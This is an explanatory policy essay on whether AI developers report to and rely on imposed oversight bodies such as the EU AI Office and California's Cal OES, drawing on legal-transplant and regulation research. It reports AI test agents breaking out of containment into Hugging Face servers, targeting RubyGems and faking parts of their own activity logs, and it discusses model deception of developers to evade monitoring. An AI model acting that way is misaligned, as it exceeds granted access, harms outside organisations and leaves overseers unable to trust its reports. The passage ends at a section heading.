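# Whether AI developers and users rely on oversight bodies imposed on them

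## What it means to rely on an imposed oversight body

Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. Each law names an oversight body, meaning a public body with the power to receive reports, investigate or penalise under AI rules. Whether AI developers and users will bring their problems to these bodies is a separate question, and the first real evidence on it came in 2026.

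Much of that evidence concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. It sent the office no formal report about an episode in May, when its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers made the May episode public, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks. More information came out through California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Around the start of October, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).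 He sued on 16 November. The complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, alleges that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing.

Relying on an oversight body here means turning to it for information, judgement, protection or redress beyond the minimum needed to avoid a penalty. OpenAI may have seen the AI Office as a useful place to take a serious problem, or as an office it had to write to when an event was bad enough. The record fits both readings, but only the first would be reliance.

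### Imposed and chosen rules

An institution is a set of rules, together with whoever applies them, that people expect others to follow. A statute can create an office on a given date, but the office becomes an institution only as companies come to expect one another to use it. A formal rule is a written rule that an authority can enforce, such as a statute. An informal network is a group of people or firms in repeated contact who share information and punish bad conduct without a written rule. For example, security staff at rival AI companies would form one if they warned each other of flaws and stopped warning any firm that abused the favour.

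An institution is imposed if an outside authority set it up and the people under it did not choose it. Government institutes to which developers voluntarily submit models for testing are therefore public but hardly imposed.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Their attitude to its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, is in dispute. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of trying to gut the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had only commented on harmonising it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI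 safety laws*, reported that by August 2026 the company was asking the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. Legislators did not impose the law on OpenAI in quite the same sense as on a smaller developer with no voice in Sacramento.

Developers also keep a say in what the rule contains. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned in the month of his veto. The statute, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, also lets a developer declare that it will meet a federal rule instead, once California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has designated that rule as at least as strict.

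New York's law also came out of a bargain. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the state's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with that of California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the compromise adopted much of the California text.

California may now move closer to imposed oversight. On 18 November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that the state take over setting baseline standards from the companies, and that officials gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and none is law yet.

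### The bodies and their powers

The American laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Illinois uses the same revenue threshold (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

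New York amended its RAISE Act to align it with California's SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. Illinois went further than both states and was the first to require audits by independent verifiers, outside organisations that check a developer's safety claims, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In Europe, the AI Office directly supervises general-purpose models and national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents.

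| Body | Law and status, December 2026 | Deadline for incident reports | Powers and penalties | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Receives incident reports and risk summaries; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | CounselStack; National Law Review |
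| New York Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act, amendments signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Makes rules and enforces them | Davis Wright Tremaine; Skadden |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Receive incident reports and redacted copies of the outside audits | Skadden; Greenberg Traurig |
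| EU AI Office | AI Act; enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Help Net Security; act legal |

Only the Californian and European duties are binding yet, so the evidence from 2026 comes from those two places. They differ in whether the body that receives reports can also penalize developers, which bears on trust. In Europe, the AI Office both receives a developer's report and can fine the developer. In California, Cal OES collects the reports and another office brings the cases. Every frontier developer there must report, but only large ones face the penalty. The Californian statute also allows either office to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies,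 after weighing trade secrets and security, so a company that reports to Cal OES cannot count on the report staying there.

### What a developer has to report

SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident", a term that New York and Illinois also use. Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds. In plain words they are:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), changes them or copies them out without permission, and a person dies or is injured;
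- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, a catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The bar for reporting an incident is therefore high. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require a casualty or actual harm from a disaster, and only deception by a model can be reportable as a near miss. The definition that determines which employees the law protects as whistleblowers is slightly wider, since it also covers property damage after a theft of model weights, according to the text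 on FindLaw.

The law's exception for tests is narrower than some reports have described. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents got loose. But the exception applies only to the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Mission Local reported that some of the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. The Hugging Face break-in could therefore arguably have belonged in the deception category if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Cal OES concluded that the event did not meet the threshold.

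The EU's term is "serious incident", which DLA Piper (2025) quotes as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than California's list because it includes indirect causes and property damage can be enough. It is also vaguer, and DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticized its undefined terms. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests that a company runs before a model goes on sale. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, experts tend to think it does not, while a Commission official holds that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026),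 in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Four levels of use

Arguments about whether an oversight body works often conflate four things that leave different evidence: that the body exists, that developers file what it requires, that they bring it more than it requires, and that they change their conduct because of it.

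Whether the body exists is the easiest thing to check. One can look for a law in force, a budget, staff, a working form and the rules the law required the body to write.

Filing can be measured by the number of incident reports, the days between discovery and report, and the risk summaries that large developers owe Cal OES every three months (or on another reasonable schedule that they may propose). The most useful figure is the share of reportable events that reached the body. It is also the hardest to get, because the total number of reportable events has to come from researchers, courts, journalists or a company's later admissions. A company that files everything may still be engaged in paper compliance, which means meeting a rule's formal requirements without changing its practice, for example by publishing a safety framework that its engineers never open.

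Developers rely on an imposed oversight body when they use it in ways the law does not require. California's statute provides a clear measure of this, because it encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. There is no penalty for leaving these incidents unreported, so each report suggests that someone thought the office worth telling. Other signs of reliance would be asking for advice before a release or giving early warning of an event that may not be serious. AI users, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system, including employers who apply one to others, can also rely on a body, mostly by complaining to it. California's reporting channel is open to the public, though the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review everyone else's.

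Changed conduct would show in later releases, tighter isolation of test systems or fewer repeat incidents, but its cause is hard to establish. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified the organisations affected and published its findings, a spokesperson told CBS News for *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. By then the company was also facing bad press, a state investigation and demands from members of Congress, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Comparing developers just above a legal threshold with those just below it, before and after the law takes effect, would be more informative. It would also show if conduct got worse, as it can through crowding out, when a formal rule weakens voluntary cooperation or informal rules. For example, a company that used to publish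 its near misses may begin to treat the legal minimum as all that anyone can ask.

Not every developer moves through the levels in order. A company can change its conduct for fear of a fine without ever seeking the body's advice, and a company that files promptly and asks for guidance may still not change its conduct.

### Why an empty inbox is hard to read

At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. Mission Local quoted the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public could not check, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and Cal OES does not have to produce annual summaries, with anonymous and aggregated figures, until 1 January 2027.

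If that summary shows no reports, the simplest explanation is that nothing reportable happened. Events may also have occurred but fallen outside the definition, which is how Cal OES interprets the summer of 2026. A developer may have failed to notice an incident. California's 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, and according to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems only when it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Or a developer may have known and kept silent because it feared a lawsuit, expected no help or thought it would not be caught. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

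Officials seem to have anticipated that fear of self-incrimination could discourage reporting. The European Commission states in its guidance on incident reports that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, and California exempts such reports from its public records law, which removes one reason not to be candid.

Evidence beyond the reports the body receives can narrow down the explanations. If researchers keep finding events that clearly met the definition but were never reported, the problem is detection or willingness to report. If every event they find falls below the threshold, the legislature defined the duty too narrowly for the reports to be much evidence about trust. RubyGems is harder to classify because the AI Act leaves unclear how severe an event must be. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, which could reflect honest legal advice or reluctance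 to report.

### Three positions

One view is that developers will file what an imposed body requires but handle their real problems elsewhere. A more hopeful view is that penalties, together with services that companies and users find useful, will draw people to these bodies over time. A third view is that reliance depends on informal networks, with developers turning to a body when the peers, evaluators and staff around them already treat it as the place to go.

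A large fine would help distinguish these explanations. If the oversight bodies exist only on paper, filings would rise after the fine but little else would change. If people rely on the bodies because they enforce rules and are useful, reports that no rule requires should follow. If reliance depends on developers' networks, the response would vary from one developer to the next, depending on whom each one associates with.

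## The case that imposed institutions stay on paper

People under a new oversight body usually already have ways of dealing with the problems it covers. A security engineer who finds a flaw in another company's system knows whom to call there, and an in-house lawyer knows which past events led to trouble. Under the new body, they must also learn another procedure, trust officials they have never met and hand over facts that could hurt them. They will do as much of this as officials can check. Officials can see whether a form arrived on time, but they can hardly tell whether the sender was candid or gave the earliest possible warning. So people file the forms and keep taking their serious problems to the contacts they already had.

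This account does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith, which is part of its strength. If it is right, a rule's fit with the people under it should matter more than the quality of its drafting. Scholars have tested a similar claim on the legal systems of whole countries.

### The transplant effect

During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a few European legal systems spread across most of the world through conquest, migration and deliberate borrowing. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, asked whether the way a country got its law still affected how well the law worked at the end of the twentieth century. Of the 49 countries they studied, 39 had received their formal law from abroad. The other ten, including England, France, Germany and the United States, had developed it largely at home.

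A recipient country counted as "receptive" if it adapted the foreign law to its own conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan's reformers first drafted on French lines, then chose a mainly German model and left room in it for local custom. Australia was receptive because its British settlers brought the law they had grown up with. Colombia met neither condition. It copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, and the few changes its legislators made showed no grasp of what the rules did for business. By this test, 11 countries were receptive and 28 were not.

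To measure how well law worked in practice, which they call legality, the three scholars took five survey scores for 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores covered the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or walk away from contracts. The five moved closely together, so the team merged them into one index that retained about 85% of their variation. They then estimated how the index varied with the type of reception, the family of law a country belonged to and membership of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. After they dropped the terms that made no significant difference, this remained:

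legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if an unreceptive recipient) − 2.1 (if in the French legal family) + 4.3 (if an OECD member)

The equation accounts for 74% of the variation between countries. An unreceptive recipient scores about three points lower on legality than an otherwise similar country, or 70% of a standard deviation (a common measure of spread). The equation has no separate term for receptive recipients because their legality was statistically indistinguishable from that of the countries where the law began. With a different set of scores, for 1997 and 1998, the gap grew to 87% of a standard deviation. Weak legality was also associated with lower income. The team estimated that Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had been a receptive recipient.

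Receptive and unreceptive countries did not differ significantly in the rights their written law gave to shareholders and creditors. Unreceptive countries scored slightly higher on creditor protection, though that gap could be due to chance. This is the most relevant comparison for oversight bodies because countries with similar written law ended up with very different law in practice.

The study's scores are national averages, so they cannot show whether a particular firm trusted a particular court. Berkowitz and colleagues had no data on how well each country's legal order worked before the foreign law arrived, and some of the unreceptive countries may already have had weaker institutions. Settlers who brought familiar law to Australia and Canada also brought money and political power. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, against 18 of the other 21, which leaves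 few cases for separating the effect of familiar law from that of money and power.

The classification is also debatable. Hong Kong counts as unreceptive, although the 1844 ordinance that introduced English law made an exception where local circumstances did not suit it, which looks like adaptation. Singapore is also classed as unreceptive, but its commercial courts now have a strong reputation. Recoding Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive did make the effect slightly larger. But a study of 49 countries over more than a century can only suggest what will happen between one oversight body and a few AI companies.

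### Why home-grown rules hold better

Boettke, Coyne and Leeson (2008), in *Institutional Stickiness and the New Development Economics*, rank institutions by how "sticky" they are, meaning how well they take hold where they are introduced. Customs that develop locally without a designer stick best, followed by rules that a country's own government designs, and then rules that foreigners design.

The ranking is based on *mētis*, a Greek word for practical knowledge that people gain by experience and cannot fully write down. One example is the New York diamond trade, where Orthodox Jewish dealers rely on signals and bonds that strangers could not reproduce from a manual. A custom that grows out of such knowledge fits it from the start, whereas a legislator has only part of that knowledge and a foreign adviser usually has less.

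They state the idea as a "regression theorem". An institution's stickiness today depends on its stickiness in the previous period, and so on back to its origin, which set the starting value. They conclude that reformers should not attempt a change they cannot trace back to some local practice.

Their cases include failures by home governments as well as foreign ones. In the 1960s and 1970s the government pressed Bali's rice farmers to crop continuously with new varieties instead of following the irrigation schedule managed by the island's water temples. Harvests rose at first, then water ran short and pests spread. They also make a more ambitious comparison between Poland and Russia after communism. Poland had tolerated some private firms and left close to 80% of its farms outside the collectives, so people there knew how private business worked. Russia had nothing comparable, and its mass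 privatisation brought corruption and organised crime. They argue that money does not explain such differences. Bosnia, whose imposed political order they judge a failure, received about $1,400 of aid per person in the first two years after its war, while Germany received about $300 after 1945.

The argument's weak point is that *mētis* is hard to observe before a reform's outcome is known. A historian can nearly always find an earlier practice that resembled a successful reform, or a custom that stood in the way of a failed one. Boettke and colleagues also chose their cases rather than sampling them. They do caution that a sticky institution is not necessarily a good one, since harmful customs can also be very sticky.

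The mechanism nonetheless gives some predictions about AI. California and New York are home governments making rules for companies based largely within their borders, so their laws belong in the middle of the ranking. For an American developer, the EU's AI Office sits nearer the bottom. Within California's law, the duty to publish a safety framework should hold better than the duty to report incidents, because several developers published such frameworks before any statute required them, while few were used to reporting to a state emergency agency. Building on existing practice does not guarantee success, however. *Informal institutions rule*, a study of economic performance in *Public Choice*, found that formal institutions succeeded only when embedded in informal ones, but also that writing informal rules into law could have harmful side effects.

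### How a rule turns into paperwork

Stickiness explains why people ignore a rule, but not why companies so often build an elaborate apparatus around it anyway. The standard answer comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations need regulators, funders and the public to see them as legitimate. To gain that legitimacy, they adopt the offices, plans and procedures these audiences expect. These structures often get in the way of the work, so managers keep the two apart, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers also avoid close inspection, and everyone involved assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. A school, for example, can check its teachers' certificates carefully but seldom look at what happens in the classroom.

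Heavier penalties may not fix this. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) applies the same research to rules for groups of AI agents and warns that stronger incentives may encourage superficial compliance. The cheapest way to avoid a fine for having no procedure is often to adopt one on paper.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found that the process can also change the law itself. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left open much of what employers had to do. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers promoted the procedures as protection against lawsuits, at first with little support from the courts. Judges gradually began to treat such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed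 employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing, among other things, that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. Employers usually proved this by pointing to a complaint procedure. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the firms subject to a law supply much of its meaning and regulators or courts then adopt the firms' version.

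A published AI safety framework could follow the same course. It names the dangers a developer tests for, the results that would trigger extra safeguards, and the people who decide. Suppose two companies publish the same framework, which promises more protection if a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a biological weapon. At one company, staff schedule the tests before anyone sets a release date, testers can delay a launch, and managers can name a launch that changed as a result. At the other, the release date comes first and testers get the model a few days before it. Managers then interpret "meaningful" in whatever way allows the release, and rewrite the threshold when a model is about to cross it. Both companies could truthfully report a safety committee, a testing schedule and a hundred completed evaluations. To tell them apart, an outsider would need release records, a log of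 objections that managers overruled, or staff testimony.

The law can unintentionally make this worse. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write and can penalize them if they don't, so a cautious lawyer will advise vague promises, which are difficult to break. If officials then accept the common wording as the industry's standard, developers will have written the standard that officials hold them to, much as employers did after 1964. The Newsom administration's proposal that the state set the baseline itself would partly prevent this.

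### A government channel that emptied

The United States built a reporting channel for technology companies, and most of its users then left. In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which shielded companies from some legal risks when they shared information about cyber threats. The next year the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which members' computers exchange signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server.

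In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that membership had fallen from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022. As The Record quoted the report, the number of indicators shared fell by 93% and CISA had no outreach strategy to recruit and keep the members who supplied data. A follow-up, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), carried the counts forward:

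| Year | Federal members | Other members | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The 2024 recovery came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the entries in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The 2022 collapse was almost as concentrated, since one federal member that had contributed about 9 million entries stopped taking part.

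Companies joined the service by choice, so it was hardly imposed on them. Federal agencies, however, were instructed by the White House in a January 2016 memorandum to take part actively. Yet federal and outside membership each fell by about 65% between 2020 and 2024, so the instruction did not keep agencies in the service at a higher rate than companies.

Some of these details fit the view that imposed channels stay on paper, but a simpler explanation, that the agency ran the service badly, accounts for much of the evidence. In support of the first view, CISA officials told the inspector general that federal bodies were reluctant to put information into the public collection and that some preferred to share only among themselves. Other users avoided the unsorted feed in favour of data tailored to their own sector. Other evidence points to poor management. The large federal contributor left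 over security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, and DHS OIG (2022) had found limited progress on the quality of the information even while membership was still growing. Only 10 of the 135 members approached answered the inspector general's later questions. They called the service useful, but people who had given up on it were unlikely to be among them.

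The service's legal basis was still unsettled in late 2026. CISA said in 2025 that it had no near-term plan to close the service and would finish weighing its costs, about $1 million a month, against its benefits by June 2026. The Act itself expired in September 2025. ABA Banking Journal's *Congress reauthorizes private-public cybersecurity framework* (2026) reported that Congress had revived it in February 2026 until 30 September. The current extension ends on 11 December. Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) reported that 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November for a ten-year renewal. The Act also protects companies that share threat data with one another, so businesses can value it highly even if they make little use of the government's own channel.

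### Imposed rules that took hold

The receptive countries are the main evidence against the view that imposition itself is the problem. French rule brought French codes to Belgium and the Netherlands around 1810. Belgium kept them after independence, and the Dutch replaced them in 1838 with their own code on the French model. Berkowitz and colleagues count both as receptive, alongside Italy, where Napoleon also introduced French law. Japan's postwar constitution also lasted, although American officials under General Douglas MacArthur drafted it in English in ten days. Boettke and colleagues attribute its survival partly to the translation, which expressed much of it in traditional Japanese terms, and partly to the occupiers' decision to work through the emperor and the existing parliament. Foreign origin made success less likely in these countries, but what happened after the rules arrived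 mattered more.

Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether rules can be moved from one society to another, as Bakardjieva Engelbrekt recounts in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*. Alan Watson pointed to the spread of Roman law through societies quite unlike Rome and concluded that rules spread easily, because lawyers like a source with authority. Pierre Legrand replied that only a "meaningless form of words" carries over. They are partly addressing different questions, since Watson's evidence concerns the adoption of rules and Legrand's objection concerns what the rules mean to people afterwards. A legislature can adopt a rule that nobody uses. Gunther Teubner takes a position between them that seems the most realistic. He argues that a borrowed rule irritates the system it enters and sets off changes that its drafters did not foresee.

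A field study in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, challenges another part of the argument, that people with working informal arrangements will not want formal ones. Pablo Balán and three colleagues worked with the provincial government to cap the price of a land title, which had often been $1,000 or more, at the official $100 and to send surveyors to people's homes. The share of households that began an application rose by 44 percentage points, and the most eager applicants were those most involved in churches, savings clubs and mutual aid groups. Membership brought expenses and obligations, and a title offered some independence from these groups. The share who received a title rose by only 14 points, so demand for titles far exceeded the state's ability to deliver them.

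These cases support a narrower claim, that an imposed body is likely to stay on paper when the people under it do not know its concepts, have had no chance to fit it to their work and find it expensive to use. Legislators can do something about each of these problems. Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously suggest spending heavily on information and training before a borrowed law takes effect.

Gold Eagle, an American initiative of 2026, builds on a channel its users already know. The White House created it as a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems find, and invited AI developers to take part. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it sends warnings through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for disclosing flaws. If stickiness works as Boettke and colleagues describe, Gold Eagle should retain its members better than Automated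 Indicator Sharing did, even though CISA helps run both.

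## The case that enforcement and usefulness lead people to use them

If security teams keep using Gold Eagle, it may be because they already know its platform or because its warnings help them fix their software. People who are hopeful about imposed oversight bodies would expect the warnings to be the reason. They think the origin of a body matters little. Companies pay tax to authorities they never chose because evasion is risky, and they sue in courts they did not design because a court judgment is useful to them. Hopeful observers would likewise expect an AI developer to go to the AI Office or Cal OES once staying silent is worse for it than reporting, or once the officials there offer something it wants.

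Enforcement and usefulness can lead developers to use an oversight body even if they don't trust its officials at first. They may file their first reports grudgingly, see what officials do with them, and then decide whether to return. This account also leaves legislators more to do than the idea of stickiness does, because they cannot give a new body a history but can set penalties, pay for investigators and make the service good.

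### When reporting pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh a crime much as they weigh other choices, by setting the gain against the punishment and the chance of getting it. The same reasoning fits a developer deciding whether to report an incident, with silence in the place of the crime. Four quantities matter:

- c, the cost of disclosure, such as legal work, bad press and leaked trade secrets;
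- p, the chance that the event surfaces anyway;
- F, the penalty for failing to report it;
- b, the benefit of reporting, such as useful advice or a warning about similar attacks elsewhere.

A developer that reports ends up with b − c. One that stays silent faces an expected loss of pF. Reporting is the better choice when b − c is greater than −pF, which rearranges to:

c < pF + b

Suppose the event has a one-in-ten chance of surfacing and reporting brings no benefit, so p = 0.1 and b = 0. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation then justifies up to $100,000 in disclosure costs. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion, which justifies up to $90 million. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows p and a regulator's first fine could be far below the maximum.

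The gap between the two penalties matters most for expensive disclosures. If a report would cost a developer $5 million, the European maximum makes reporting worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes about 0.6%. In California, even certain exposure would cost the developer only $1 million per violation. Unless the attorney general could count several violations, the state would have to make reporting cheaper or more useful to get that report.

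Gary Becker argued that an authority can make up for a low chance of catching offenders by punishing them more heavily. A state with low penalties has to raise the chance of catching them instead. Much of that chance depends on people outside the regulator's office, such as the researchers who found the RubyGems episode, journalists, and employees, whom California's law protects if they speak up.

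### What the formula leaves out

Silence does not always spare a developer the cost of disclosure. If the event surfaces anyway, the bad press arrives along with the penalty, so silence costs p(c + F) and the condition becomes:

c < (pF + b) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.1 this changes little, and the two limits rise to about $111,000 and $100 million. At even odds of exposure they reach $1 million and $900 million, so a developer should accept a disclosure cost as large as the whole penalty. Customers and staff may also think worse of a company that hid an incident than of one that announced it, which strengthens the case for reporting.

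The risk of lawsuits can make companies more or less willing to report problems. A report records what the company knew about a problem and when, which could help anyone who later sues. But hiding the problem can look worse in court, and a suit such as California's against OpenAI can put far more at stake than a penalty for failing to report.

Uncertainty about whether an event must be reported mostly weakens the incentive to report it. The formula assumes that the event was reportable. If a developer's lawyers see only a 50% chance that a regulator would consider it reportable, the expected penalty halves, and the European limit in the example drops from $90 million to $45 million. Under California's narrow definition, that chance is often close to zero.

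A company's decision to report also depends on more than one person. An engineer who notices that an agent has left its test environment may fear blame and keep quiet, so the lawyer who decides about reporting never hears of it. A larger fine won't fix this unless it leads managers to make it safe for staff to bring them bad news.

### French law in occupied Germany

The formula does not depend on who wrote the rule. If that is right, even a conqueror's law should be able to take hold, and economists and historians have long argued over one such case. Between 1792 and 1815, France controlled parts of western and northern Germany. It abolished the guilds, which decided who could practise a trade, and introduced a civil code that put nobles and commoners under the same rules. It also ended serfdom and began to dismantle feudal claims on land.

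Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, compared 19 German states and provinces by how many years each spent under French rule. The Rhineland and the Palatinate spent 19 years, five other territories six, Hanover three and the other 11 none. France took territory to protect its borders and spread its revolution, and could not have known which regions would later industrialise, so the four economists treat the occupation as close to an experiment.

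The economists measured prosperity by urbanisation, the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. In 1750 the occupied and unoccupied territories west of the river Elbe were about level, at 8.1% and 7.7%. The economists still found no effect of French rule in 1850. By 1900, each year of occupation was associated with about 0.63 percentage points of extra urbanisation, or 12 points for a territory that France had held for 19 years. They argue that the effect was delayed because open trades and equal law mattered most once industry arrived.

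The estimates are fragile. The figure for 1900 is not statistically significant on its own. The estimates for 1850, 1875 and 1900 are jointly close to significance at the usual 5% level if larger territories are given more weight, but far from it if all territories are weighted equally. In an earlier version with the same title, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) rejected outright the view that institutions cannot be "transplanted". In the 2011 version, they added that the positive effects are significant only in some of their analyses and that one historical episode may not generalise.

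Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, attack the dates on which the study rests. The original authors had built an index of reform by averaging the number of years for which each reform had been in force. Kopsidis and Bromley removed the abolition of serfdom from it, because serfdom had largely died out before the French came, and corrected 31 of the remaining 57 dates. Most of the gap between occupied and unoccupied regions then disappeared:

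| Territories | Reform index in 1850, original dates | Reform index in 1850, corrected dates |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied by France | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a civil code. Kopsidis and Bromley date Prussia's to 1807, when a royal edict introduced much the same freedoms, while the original paper uses 1900, the date of the code itself. In a study of economic growth, a law's effect seems more important than its title, so the critics have the stronger argument here.

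They also offer coal as a rival explanation for the growth of towns. German mining and steel grew rapidly after 1840, when railways created demand and English engineers helped miners reach deeper seams. The original study found similar results when it left out the coal-rich Ruhr as a check. But it kept the Rhineland, which also became a major coal producer and was one of the two territories that France had held longest.

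Later research has not settled the matter. *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* (Donges, Meier and Silva) finds more than twice as many patents per person in the German counties the French occupied longest as in unoccupied ones. *Can Institutional Transplants Work?* (Edwards, 2021) points out that western Prussia was already richer than the east before the French arrived, and finds no benefit from French rule after allowing for that. *Institutional Transplant and Cultural Proximity* (Lecce and Ogliari, 2019) reports that French reforms brought better long-term results in Prussian counties whose religion was closer to that of France. This would fit the transplant effect, but Edwards finds no sign of it once he accounts for regional differences.

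The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that imposed law always does damage, but too weak to show that it helped. It also concerns towns and patents, so we can learn little from it about how many people brought their disputes to the new courts. Events after Napoleon's defeat are better evidence about reliance. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned and undid most of the reforms. In the Rhineland, a new elite that owed its position to French law fought successfully to keep the imposed civil and commercial codes under Prussian rule, because the codes were useful to them.

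The French abolished the guilds, which removed a rival to the new rules. No AI regulator has that advantage. The AI Office and Cal OES have to compete with the contacts that developers already have.

### Trust that outlived an empire

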